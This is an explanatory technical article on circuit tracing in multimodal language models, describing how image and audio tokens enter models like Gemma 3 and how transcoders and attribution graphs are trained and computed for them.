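# Circuit tracing across image and audio tokens in multimodal language models

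## How images and sound enter a language model, and how circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model produced a particular output. It replaces the parts of the model that are hardest to interpret with approximations made of many small units called features, each meant to stand for one recognisable property. It then draws a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*. A companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's production models.

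Both papers traced text prompts, and so has most work since. Many language models now also accept pictures or sound. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to one of them, Google's open model Gemma 3. To follow that work, readers need to know how a picture becomes something a language model can process and how tracing works when the input is only text.

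### From a picture to 256 tokens

A language model processes a sequence of positions called tokens, each of which ordinarily holds a word or part of one. Before the first layer, the model looks up a learned vector for each text token in an embedding table, which has one vector per vocabulary entry. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

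A picture has no entry in that table. The common solution is to put two further networks in front of the language model. An encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a much smaller adapter (also called a projector) converts those vectors to the size the language model takes as input. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the result as a simple concatenation. If the encoder produces $m$ image vectors $v_1$ to $v_m$, and the text supplies $n$ ordinary embeddings $e_1$ to $e_n$, the language model receives

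$$\big(\text{proj}(v_1),\ \ldots,\ \text{proj}(v_m),\ e_1,\ \ldots,\ e_n\big),$$

with $\text{proj}$ standing for the adapter. A model built this way is an adapter-based model.

Gemma 3 is a typical case. Its software first resizes the picture to 896×896 pixels. The encoder is a version of SigLIP, a vision network of about 400 million parameters trained to match images with their captions. It divides the picture into a 64×64 grid of 4,096 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. Each patch becomes a vector of 1,152 numbers and passes through 27 layers, according to the module listing in Ji (2025), *Gemma explained*. In these layers, each patch's vector can incorporate information from every other patch.

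The adapter then shrinks the grid. Its code, published in the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, first averages each 4×4 block of patch vectors, which leaves a 16×16 grid of 256 vectors. It then normalises them and multiplies each by a single matrix to match the language model's width, which is 2,560 numbers in the 4-billion-parameter version. Each of the 256 vectors corresponds in position to a square of 56×56 pixels, but 27 layers have mixed information across the whole picture before the averaging, so the vector for the top left corner may well carry information about the bottom right.

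The last step is to insert the image vectors into the prompt. The user's text contains a start-of-image marker where the picture belongs. The software expands that marker into a run of placeholder tokens, with an end-of-image marker after them and line breaks on both sides, according to the documentation of MaxText, another open-source library. vLLM's code then overwrites the placeholders' embeddings with the 256 image vectors. The language model processes the result as one sequence, and its layers apply the same weights to every position. When the user asks a short question about one picture, more than 90% of the tokens in the sequence come from the picture.

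In Gemma 3, a text token can attend only to earlier positions, but image tokens can attend to one another in both directions. The order in which the software lays out the image grid therefore matters less.

Google kept the encoder frozen while training the language model. The 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions share the same encoder, while the 1-billion-parameter version has none and handles only text. Details that the encoder blurs away never reach the language model, so tracing the language model cannot recover them. In a short training run with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the Gemma team varied the input resolution while always passing on 256 tokens. The score on DocVQA, a test of reading scanned documents, rose from 31.9 at 256×256 pixels to 59.8 at 896×896. An optional procedure, Pan & Scan, adds enlarged crops of the picture, each with its own 256 tokens. Hugging Face's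 *Gemma 3* documentation lists it as off by default.

### LLaVA, and the same route for sound

LLaVA, the other family of image models that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has the same three parts as Gemma 3 but was trained differently. Gemma 3's language model was pretrained with images, whereas Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, started from a finished text model, Vicuna, and attached CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. The adapter was a single matrix $\mathbf{W}$, which turns CLIP's output $\mathbf{Z}_v$ into vectors $\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{Z}_v$ of the same size as word embeddings. The team first froze both large networks and trained only $\mathbf{W}$ on 595,000 image–caption pairs, which they compare to training a "visual tokenizer" for the language model. They then trained $\mathbf{W}$ and the language model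 together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and raised the resolution to 336×336 pixels. It doesn't pool the patches, so the language model receives the full 24×24 grid as 576 tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026).

Sound enters the model in a similar way. *FireRedAudio* (2026) converts a recording into 100 spectral snapshots a second, each listing the sound's energy in different frequency bands. An encoder initialised from the weights of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turns these into 50 vectors a second, and an adapter reduces them to 12.5 a second and matches their width to the language model's. *Voxtral* (2025) uses the same final rate to keep the input short. Half an hour of audio would fill 90,000 positions at 50 vectors a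 second, and the adapter cuts that to 22,500. Each audio token then represents 80 milliseconds of sound (*Voxtral Realtime*, 2026). Some models instead add discrete sound codes to the vocabulary, 2,048 of them in the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), and a few have no separate encoder.

### A token without a name

These image and audio tokens are continuous vectors, which is important for anyone trying to explain a model. A text token comes from a fixed list, so an analyst who finds that position 7 mattered can look up the token there, such as "Dallas". An image token can be any vector the adapter produces, so it has no vocabulary entry to tell the analyst what it represents.

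One way to interpret an image token is to find the vocabulary entries closest to its vector. Krojer and colleagues tested this on 15 models, using GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five nearest entries described the patch, its surroundings or the wider image. Averaged over models and layers, comparison with the input embeddings gave a fitting description for 32% of image tokens, and comparison with the output vocabulary, known as the logit lens, did so for 24%. The share rose to 68% when they compared image tokens with text vectors from inside the model, where each word's vector already reflects its context in the sentence. The judge's agreement with human annotators was substantial but far from perfect, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between 32% and 68% is too wide to be explained by judging errors. Image tokens do seem to carry content that language can describe, and comparing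 them with text vectors from inside the model identifies it more often than comparing them with the vocabulary.

### Residual stream, features and transcoders

Once inside the language model, every token has a running vector, its residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

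$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Attention, the sum over "heads" $h$, moves information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and we can ask how much each contributed.

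MLPs are the main obstacle to interpreting such a model. A single MLP neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, possibly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's vector space that ideally each correspond to a single property of the input or output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features by learning to reconstruct the model's activations from a large dictionary of them, only a few of which can be active at once.

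A transcoder has the same structure and a different target. Where an SAE takes in an activation and reproduces that activation, a transcoder takes in what the MLP received and reproduces what the MLP put out:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input at one token. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a feature's encoder vector; its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, determines how active the feature is, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the same feature's decoder vector, the contribution it makes to the output when active. The dictionary is far larger than the vector it explains. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

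$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x)\rVert_1,$$

in which the first term penalises errors in the output and the second penalises having many features active.

This change of target matters for tracing causes because SAEs placed before and after an MLP leave the MLP between the two sets of features, so the link between them varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one sentence. One cannot tell from that result whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation, so the direct connection between two features at the same token becomes a fixed number that one can read off the weights.

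Transcoder features appear to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, a small text model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE. That difference is too small to be meaningful with samples of this size, and the researchers rated the features themselves.

Anthropic's version of the tool is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

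$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

A property that the original model re-amplifies over ten layers can then appear as one feature that affects many layers, where separate transcoders might need a chain of ten features. The graphs become simpler, but training takes more compute. Ameisen and colleagues say that ordinary per-layer transcoders also give useful results, and much of the work on open models relies on them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used per-layer transcoders to trace text models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues trained the same kind for Gemma 3.

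### The replacement model and the attribution graph

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders, while leaving attention unchanged, gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained led to the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They excluded easy tokens by testing only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time is a shaky basis for explaining the original.

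They therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. Where a transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference back, and the graph shows it as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at the values the original model computed. The corrected version reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

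An attribution graph maps this corrected model on a single prompt. It has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, the error nodes, and the candidate output tokens with their scores (logits). An edge gives the amount by which one node directly raised or lowered another, and this amount is exact as long as the frozen parts stay frozen. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced them. The graph records what information attention moved from one position to another, but not why attention moved it.

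Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that matter least for the output. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, it cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them most and the output tokens they promote, and group similar features by hand.

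The standard example comes from Lindsey and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" feed features for "Texas", which combine with features for "say a capital" to activate features for "say Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses both the two-step path and a shortcut.

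A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so researchers tested it by intervening in Claude. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that were not capitals. In the most telling test, the researchers turned down the "Texas" features and turned up the "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Effects on the final answer are stronger evidence than effects on other features, because the intervention method forces some of those features to agree with the graph.

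Lindsey and colleagues report that they found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

### What image and audio tokens put in doubt

If the prompt contained a photograph of the Dallas skyline instead of the word "Dallas", the graph's arithmetic would stay the same, because the language model's layers treat an image token as one more position with a residual stream. But three assumptions behind the text example would no longer hold.

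One question is whether the transcoder's dictionary covers the new tokens. A transcoder learns its features from the activations in its training data, so one trained only on text has had no examples from which to learn a feature for reflecting glass or the sound of a vowel. The graph would still be complete, because error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses, but it would be almost useless if most of the photograph's influence ran through those nodes.

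Another question is whether researchers can name the features. On text, a researcher reads the highlighted words and usually sees the pattern. An image token has no word to highlight, and Yang and colleagues write that activations there "remain opaque". The matching 56-pixel square is only a weak clue because the encoder has so thoroughly mixed information from across the picture. For audio, the matching 80 milliseconds of speech is shorter than most syllables.

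The last question is whether these are the same features that the model uses for text. If the photograph activated the same "Texas" features as the word "Dallas", years of labels from text would also apply to images, and a single circuit would handle both inputs. Early results suggest this but don't settle it. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input and in early layers most resemble text vectors from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, as if they skipped the stage at which a model assembles words into meanings. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. At the input, the nearest neighbours of a text token are mostly variants of the same word, while image vectors are already organised by meaning. But both results compare whole vectors, and two vectors can be close together even when the MLPs process them through different features.

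## Training transcoders on image tokens

Training pushes a transcoder's features to detect patterns in the MLP's input that help reduce the average error over the training data. A transcoder trained only on text may still respond to image tokens, as some features in text-trained SAEs do, but it was not trained to reconstruct them well.

The usual measure of what a transcoder misses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

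$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $y$ is the MLP's real output, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's prediction of it, and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1.

Even a change of subject within text can raise the FVU sharply. SAIL Lab's *MedGemma Circuit Tools* contains transcoders for two layers of MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders were trained only on radiology reports. The layer-17 transcoder left 0.4% of the variance unexplained on similar reports and 11.6% on Wikipedia text, about 30 times as much. The layer-29 transcoder's error grew by almost the same factor, from 0.15% to 3.9%, although SAIL Lab describes it as largely general. Each figure comes from only 64 documents, but the increases are large. Moving from radiology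 reports to photographs would be a much bigger change than moving to Wikipedia, because image tokens don't come from the embedding table that both kinds of text share. SAIL Lab hasn't tested its transcoders on image tokens, even though MedGemma can read medical scans.

### What Gemma Scope 2 covers

Google has published a large set of dictionaries for Gemma 3. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models. The transcoders that cover every layer come in two sizes, with roughly 16,000 or 256,000 features, and aim for about 10 or 100 active features per token. Some are skip transcoders, which add a plain matrix from input to output:

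$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

The matrix handles whatever part of the MLP's behaviour is linear and leaves the features to cover the rest.

The team trained all of these dictionaries only on text, including the transcoders for the 4B, 12B and 27B models, which accept images. The text came from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text, and for the chat versions the team continued training on users' prompts with Gemma's own replies. They also evaluated the dictionaries on text unless they noted otherwise.

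The gap is wider for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 CLTs only for the 270M and 1B Gemma 3 models, neither of which takes images. The versions that do start at 4B. The model card for the 4B release, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, could mislead readers because its folder guide describes a "clt" folder, even though its introduction limits CLTs to the two small models. The guide appears to be text shared between releases, since its worked example refers to SAEs for the 270M model. Circuit-tracer, the software that most open work uses for attribution graphs, also offers only per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3, according to *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025).

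The probable reason is the number of parameters a CLT needs. McDougall and colleagues note that the parameter count of a multi-layer dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers, because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. For Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, per-layer transcoders need 34 decoder matrices, while a CLT needs 34 + 33 + … + 1 = 595. With 40,960 features per layer and vectors of 2,560 numbers, the CLT's decoders would have about 62 billion parameters, some 15 times as many as Gemma 3 4B itself.

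### Two recipes for Gemma 3 4B

Two groups have trained per-layer transcoders for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B on data that includes images: Yang and colleagues, and Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*.

| | Yang and colleagues | Damianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | Probably 163,840 | 40,960 |
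| Active features per token | At most 48 | At most 64 |
| Text-only data | 144,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens | 200 million tokens, as a first stage |
| Data with images | 216,000 pictures with captions or questions | 300 million tokens, as a second stage |
| Training time | About 60 hours on 8 H100 GPUs | About 7 hours per layer on one A100 GPU |
| Reported FVU | Curves for each layer | 0.049, averaged over layers |

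Both groups replaced the original transcoders' L1 penalty, $\lambda_1 \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$, with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. The L1 term limits the number of active features by penalising the size of their activations, so it also shrinks features that should be strongly active. With TopK, $k$ fixes the sparsity and training only has to minimise the error.

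Damianos and colleagues compared the two methods and found an average FVU of 0.078 for the L1 version and 0.049 for top-64. They don't say how many features the L1 version left active, so part of the gap could come from a difference in sparsity. The other settings scored 0.051 for top-32, 0.049 for top-128 and 0.054 for top-256. A transcoder allowed 256 active features can represent anything that one allowed 64 can, so the higher error at top-256 must come from training. This suggests that differences of a few thousandths between these runs mean little. Damianos and colleagues also don't say what mixture of data they measured FVU on, or give separate figures for image and text tokens.

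Yang and colleagues probably used 163,840 features per layer, four times as many as Damianos and colleagues, but they describe the dictionary size inconsistently. They give it as $N_{\text{latents}} \cdot d_{\text{model}} \cdot 34$, with $N_{\text{latents}} = 64$ and $d_{\text{model}} = 2{,}560$. This comes to about 5.6 million, which could be the number of features in each layer's transcoder or the total across all 34. They also define $N_{\text{latents}}$ as the number of features in a single transcoder, which would mean 64 features per transcoder, and elsewhere call it an expansion factor. The last description fits the software they built on. According to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the number of features is the expansion factor multiplied by the width of the layer's output, and the learning rate scales with that number. Yang and colleagues' learning-rate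 formula contains the same product, 64 × 2,560, which equals 163,840.

Images appear in 60% of the examples Yang and colleagues used to train their transcoders but make up only about 16% of the tokens, or slightly less if captions and questions are counted. Training ran for 30,000 steps on batches of 12, or one pass through 360,000 examples. Of these, 144,000 are ImageNet photographs with captions, and 72,000 are images with questions and answers, drawn evenly from the 50 parts of the Cauldron collection. At 256 tokens each, these 216,000 images yield about 55 million image tokens. The remaining 144,000 examples are text-only sequences, which yield about 295 million text tokens. If every token counts equally in the training error, text had roughly five times as much influence as images on which features the transcoders learned.

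Damianos and colleagues probably used far more image tokens than Yang and colleagues. They don't break down their 300 million multimodal tokens, but in a Gemma 3 prompt with one picture and a short question, the picture takes up more than 90% of the positions. If their data were like that, they trained on around 270 million image tokens, five times as many as Yang and colleagues. Their pictures were less varied, though, because COCO and VQAv2 draw on the same pool of everyday photographs, and the third source, CLEVR, consists of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

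The variety of image tokens may matter more than their number. In their supplement, Yang and colleagues observe that most pictures are too simple for all 256 tokens to activate different features, and that in bad cases an analyst may learn no more about the features from the whole picture than from one text token. They raise this as a problem for labelling features, but it also applies to training, because a transcoder learns little more from two hundred neighbouring tokens of blue sky than from one of them.

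Nobody has established what share of images in the training data works best. *Line of Sight* (2025), which trained SAEs on five middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT, calls it imperative to balance the numbers of text and image tokens. Yang and colleagues compared only their own mixture and training without images, and Damianos and colleagues report only one mixture.

Few transcoders exist for other image models. In *Sparse Transcoders for Qwen2.5-VL-7B*, the independent developer KokosDev announced a set for all 28 layers of that model, with 8,192 features per layer. About 10% of these features, or some 800, are active per token, compared with 48 or 64 in the Gemma 3 sets. Any graph built from them would therefore be much denser.

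### Features that never fire

A large dictionary is useful only if its features activate. A feature that stays inactive for a long stretch of training is called dead, although it can become active again. Yang and colleagues tracked dead features at expansion factors of 32, 64 and 128, and found that their number varied substantially between the three. Early layers such as layer 3 also had many more dead features than middle layers such as layer 15.

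Yang and colleagues suspect that many features in early layers are dead because the encoder may have packed many properties together in the image vectors there. A transcoder that can't separate those properties may rely on a small group of features that fire all the time, leaving the rest unused. A much larger dictionary might then help, even though part of the present one is unused. They believe that features for colours, textures and simple patterns exist in these layers, but say they have no reliable way to extract them. Early layers may instead do less and need fewer features, and no experiment yet separates the two explanations. One could check whether the dead features come back when the training data contain more pictures, or more varied ones.

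A traced graph is likely to be least informative in the layers just after image tokens enter the language model.

Layer 11 is an exception to the smooth trend, with a training curve clearly different from those of the layers around it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its attention. Most of Gemma 3's layers attend only to nearby tokens, but layer 11 attends to the whole sequence, so its MLP receives information from all of it. They give the same reason for finding its transcoder harder to interpret. However, one in every six Gemma 3 layers has this global attention. If attention is the cause, several other layers should stand out in the same way, but Yang and colleagues discuss only layer 11.

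Damianos and colleagues don't report a rate of dead features, but one of their analyses hints that theirs were rare. They counted how many different tokens each feature fired on across 10,000 samples from the photograph collection Flickr30K. Their breakdown accounts for all 40,960 features in a layer and has no category for features that never fired. A dictionary a quarter of the size would be easier to fill. They don't say which layer the breakdown describes, or whether it averages over several, so the early layers could still have more dead features.

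### Comparing FVU across kinds of data

Yang and colleagues also trained a set of transcoders on text alone. The multimodal set had a lower FVU than the text-only set at every layer. The gap was widest in the middle, around layer 15, and narrowed towards the top. They suggest that visual features add constraints that make the model's activations easier to explain, and that the middle layers are where the model merges visual information with meaning.

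The comparison can't support that conclusion, because each set was scored on its own kind of data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The text-only transcoders reconstructed text tokens, while the multimodal ones reconstructed a mixture of text and image tokens. Image tokens could well be easier to reconstruct, since neighbouring patches of a picture resemble each other, and that alone may explain the multimodal transcoders' lower score.

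The mixture can even lower FVU when the transcoder reconstructs neither kind of token any better. Suppose a share $p$ of the tokens come from images, and that image and text tokens have average MLP outputs $\mu_{\text{img}}$ and $\mu_{\text{text}}$ and variances $V_{\text{img}}$ and $V_{\text{text}}$. The variance of the mixture, which is the denominator of FVU, is

$$V_{\text{mix}} = p\,V_{\text{img}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{text}} + p(1-p)\,\lVert \mu_{\text{img}} - \mu_{\text{text}}\rVert^2.$$

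The last term grows with the distance between the two averages. The transcoder can reproduce it very easily, since it only has to distinguish images from text. For example, if $p = 0.16$, as in Yang and colleagues' data, the two kinds of token have equal variance $V$, and the squared distance between the averages is $3V$, then the denominator rises to about $1.4V$. A transcoder that misses 10% of the variance within each kind would then have an FVU of 0.07 instead of 0.10. Nobody has published the real distance for Gemma 3's MLP outputs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

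Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They trained SAEs on three image-reading models, using 50,000 pairs of pictures and questions. They trained one version on all tokens, one on image tokens only and one on text tokens only, and the text-only version had the lowest FVU. This doesn't refute Yang and colleagues, because the set-ups differ. Batra and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream and started from existing dictionaries trained on ordinary language models, which favoured text. Their text tokens also came from prompts containing a picture, so they could already carry visual information. They report that training on image tokens rotated early-layer features further from their starting directions, and attribute this to a mismatch between the adapter's output and the vectors a language model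 normally receives. If the MLP outputs show a similar mismatch, the last term in the formula above could be large.

A low FVU can also hide errors for a reason unrelated to images. Language models produce a few extremely large values, known as massive activations, which can put most of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that an SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction accurately and everything else poorly. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the FVU on the rest is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported figure. The paper's SAEs for the text model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The effect was much milder for Gemma Scope 2, where the FVU outside the main direction was about 2.1 times the total FVU.

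Delisle and Tan studied residual-stream SAEs on text, and MLP outputs may behave differently. But neither Gemma 3 group reports correcting for outliers, and image tokens may add more, since earlier work found that vision networks produce unusually large vectors at background patches. Very low figures, such as SAIL Lab's 0.4% and Damianos and colleagues' 0.049, should be checked for the effect of outliers before anyone treats them as proof of a nearly complete dictionary.

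A fair test of text-trained transcoders against multimodal ones would run unseen pictures through Gemma 3 4B, record the MLP's inputs and outputs at the image positions, and apply both sets of transcoders to these recordings. The two sets should match in dictionary size, $k$ and number of training tokens. The variance used to normalize reconstruction error should come from image tokens alone, with any dominant direction removed. Repeating the measurement at text positions would show whether adding pictures to the training data made the transcoders worse at text.

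FVU also treats all errors alike, whether or not they affect the answer. A useful additional test would insert the transcoders' outputs into the model at the image positions and measure how much worse its predictions become, as McDougall and colleagues did for SAEs on text. A rough version would need no new training, because Google's text-trained transcoders and Yang and colleagues' multimodal ones are public. The two sets differ in size and in how they enforce sparsity, so only a large difference in the results would be informative.

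### Duplicate features and cross-layer transcoders

In the graphs they traced, Yang and colleagues often saw many nearly identical visual features firing together, a problem that better training data would not solve. They suspect the cause is cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. Each per-layer transcoder is trained on a single layer, so it learns its own copy of the feature. A graph might then contain ten nodes for the roundness of a planet, each with a slightly different label and a tenth of the influence, and an analyst has to recognise and group them by hand.

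Text models have the same problem. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) name these repeated features as one reason attribution graphs grow to hundreds of nodes. McDougall and colleagues ran into them when they tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, because the joined dictionary held several features for roughly the same concept. They solved this by going through the layers in order. Each time they selected a feature, they excluded the features in later layers whose encoder vectors best matched its decoder vector.

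A CLT avoids the duplication because a single feature can write to all later layers. When McDougall and colleagues compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders on a text prompt for Gemma 3 1B, the CLT needed fewer nodes to account for any given share of the influence on the output. Adding skip connections reduced the number of nodes for both designs. Google's per-layer transcoders for the 4B model include versions with skip connections, so researchers could already test whether these help on images.

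CLTs have less of an advantage in reproducing a model's behaviour. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trained both kinds of transcoder on CLIP's vision encoder and found that they had very similar effects on image classification. Both stayed close to the original model's performance when they replaced only late layers, and both did much worse when they replaced every layer at every token. The experiment used an encoder, not a language model, but it suggests that the reason to use CLTs on image tokens is that they produce simpler graphs.

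How much a CLT would simplify the graphs depends on where the duplicates come from, and Yang and colleagues don't count them by source. A CLT can merge copies of a feature across layers but not across positions, because an attribution graph has a separate node for each position. An object that covers 40 image tokens may activate the same feature 40 times. A large dictionary may also split one concept into several similar features within a layer, and a CLT wouldn't prevent that. One could settle this by counting how many near-duplicates in the existing graphs share a layer, a position or neither.

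Software for training CLTs on open models has improved. Draye and colleagues divide the features among several GPUs, skip the calculations for inactive features and store compressed activations on disk. With 8 H100 GPUs, they trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, using 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers and 300 million tokens of web text. Compression cut the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. They describe their software as the first open-source implementation to train CLTs on a language model of that size.

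For Gemma 3 4B, the decoders would be about 5.5 times as large with the same number of features per layer, because the model has more than twice as many layers and wider vectors. The uncompressed activations for 300 million tokens would take up roughly 50 terabytes. Storing them would also mean that the vision encoder had to process each image only once, however many times the researchers retrained the dictionary. Draye and colleagues' examples all use text, so training a CLT on image tokens would also require adding support for images.

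## Building an attribution graph from image tokens to an answer

Once a model has transcoders for every layer, tracing an answer needs no more training. Ameisen and colleagues designed the procedure for text, and Hanna and Ameisen describe a version for per-layer transcoders. Yang and colleagues applied that version to images. Each graph explains one output token on one prompt. Yang and colleagues needed two graphs to trace a caption about a sea otter, because Gemma 3 writes the animal's name as two tokens.

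### From one run to a graph

Suppose a user shows Gemma 3 a photograph of a red mug and asks what colour it is. The tracing software first runs this prompt through the original model and stores the input and output of every MLP at every position, along with the attention patterns and normalisation factors.

It then applies each layer's transcoder to the stored MLP inputs to find out which features are active and how strongly. At each layer and position, it also computes the error term,

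$$e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x),$$

and adds it back to the transcoder's output.

Once the software freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors, the only operations between one feature and the next are additions and multiplications by fixed matrices. Doubling a feature's activation therefore doubles its direct contribution to the input of every later feature.

The software can now compute the edges, working backwards from the output. It starts with the most probable next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to 10 tokens. For each of these targets, one backward pass through the frozen model computes how sensitive the target is to the residual stream at every earlier layer and position. Multiplying that sensitivity by what each source wrote there gives all the edges into the target at once. The software then repeats this with the most influential features as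 targets.

An edge measures only a direct effect because the backward pass does not go through intermediate features. If the mug's shape activates a feature for crockery and that feature affects the answer, the graph shows two edges in a row. The last step is pruning the graph.

### The edge formula

For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, the edge is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J_{s\to t}\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}.$$

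Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt. Its decoder vector, $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$, is what the source adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. The target's encoder vector, $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$, is the direction in the residual stream that the target responds to. The Jacobian $J_{s\to t}$, a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix in Gemma 3 4B, describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's layer and position affects the residual stream at the target's layer and position when attention and normalisation are frozen. The product $w_{s\to t}$ is the "virtual weight" between the two features.

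Leaving the normalisation factors aside, Ameisen and colleagues write $J$ as a sum over all the paths $p$ that information could take from source to target:

$$J_{s\to t} = \sum_{p} \prod_{i\in p} \pi_i.$$

Each $\pi_i$ is one step up through the layers. If the information stays at its position, the step is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If an attention head moves it to another position, the step is the head's attention weight multiplied by a fixed matrix, called OV, that determines what the head copies. A path can contain several such moves. For example, information about the mug could pass from one image token to another and then to the last word of the question without going through a feature on the way, and the graph would show the whole path as a single edge.

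The formula changes slightly for other kinds of node. If the source is an input token, its embedding replaces $a_s f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$, and if the source is an error node, its error vector does. If the target is an output token, the encoder vector becomes the vector the model uses to score that token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Hanna and Ameisen subtract the average so that an edge shows what favours "red" in particular, rather than what raises every token's score.

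Yang and colleagues describe a node's pre-activation, its value before ReLU or TopK, as exactly the sum of its incoming edges. This is true only if the sum includes the error nodes and the biases:

$$h_t = \sum_{\text{features}} A_{s\to t} + \sum_{\text{inputs}} A_{s\to t} + \sum_{\text{errors}} A_{s\to t} + \beta_t.$$

The last term, $\beta_t$, combines the target's own encoder bias with the decoder biases of the earlier transcoders, carried forward by $J$. Yang and colleagues' transcoders have both kinds of bias, but their equation omits them. This doesn't change any individual edge, but a feature can be more or less active than you would expect from its visible inputs. The researchers also ran the attribution in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits, so the sum would be approximate even with the bias term included.

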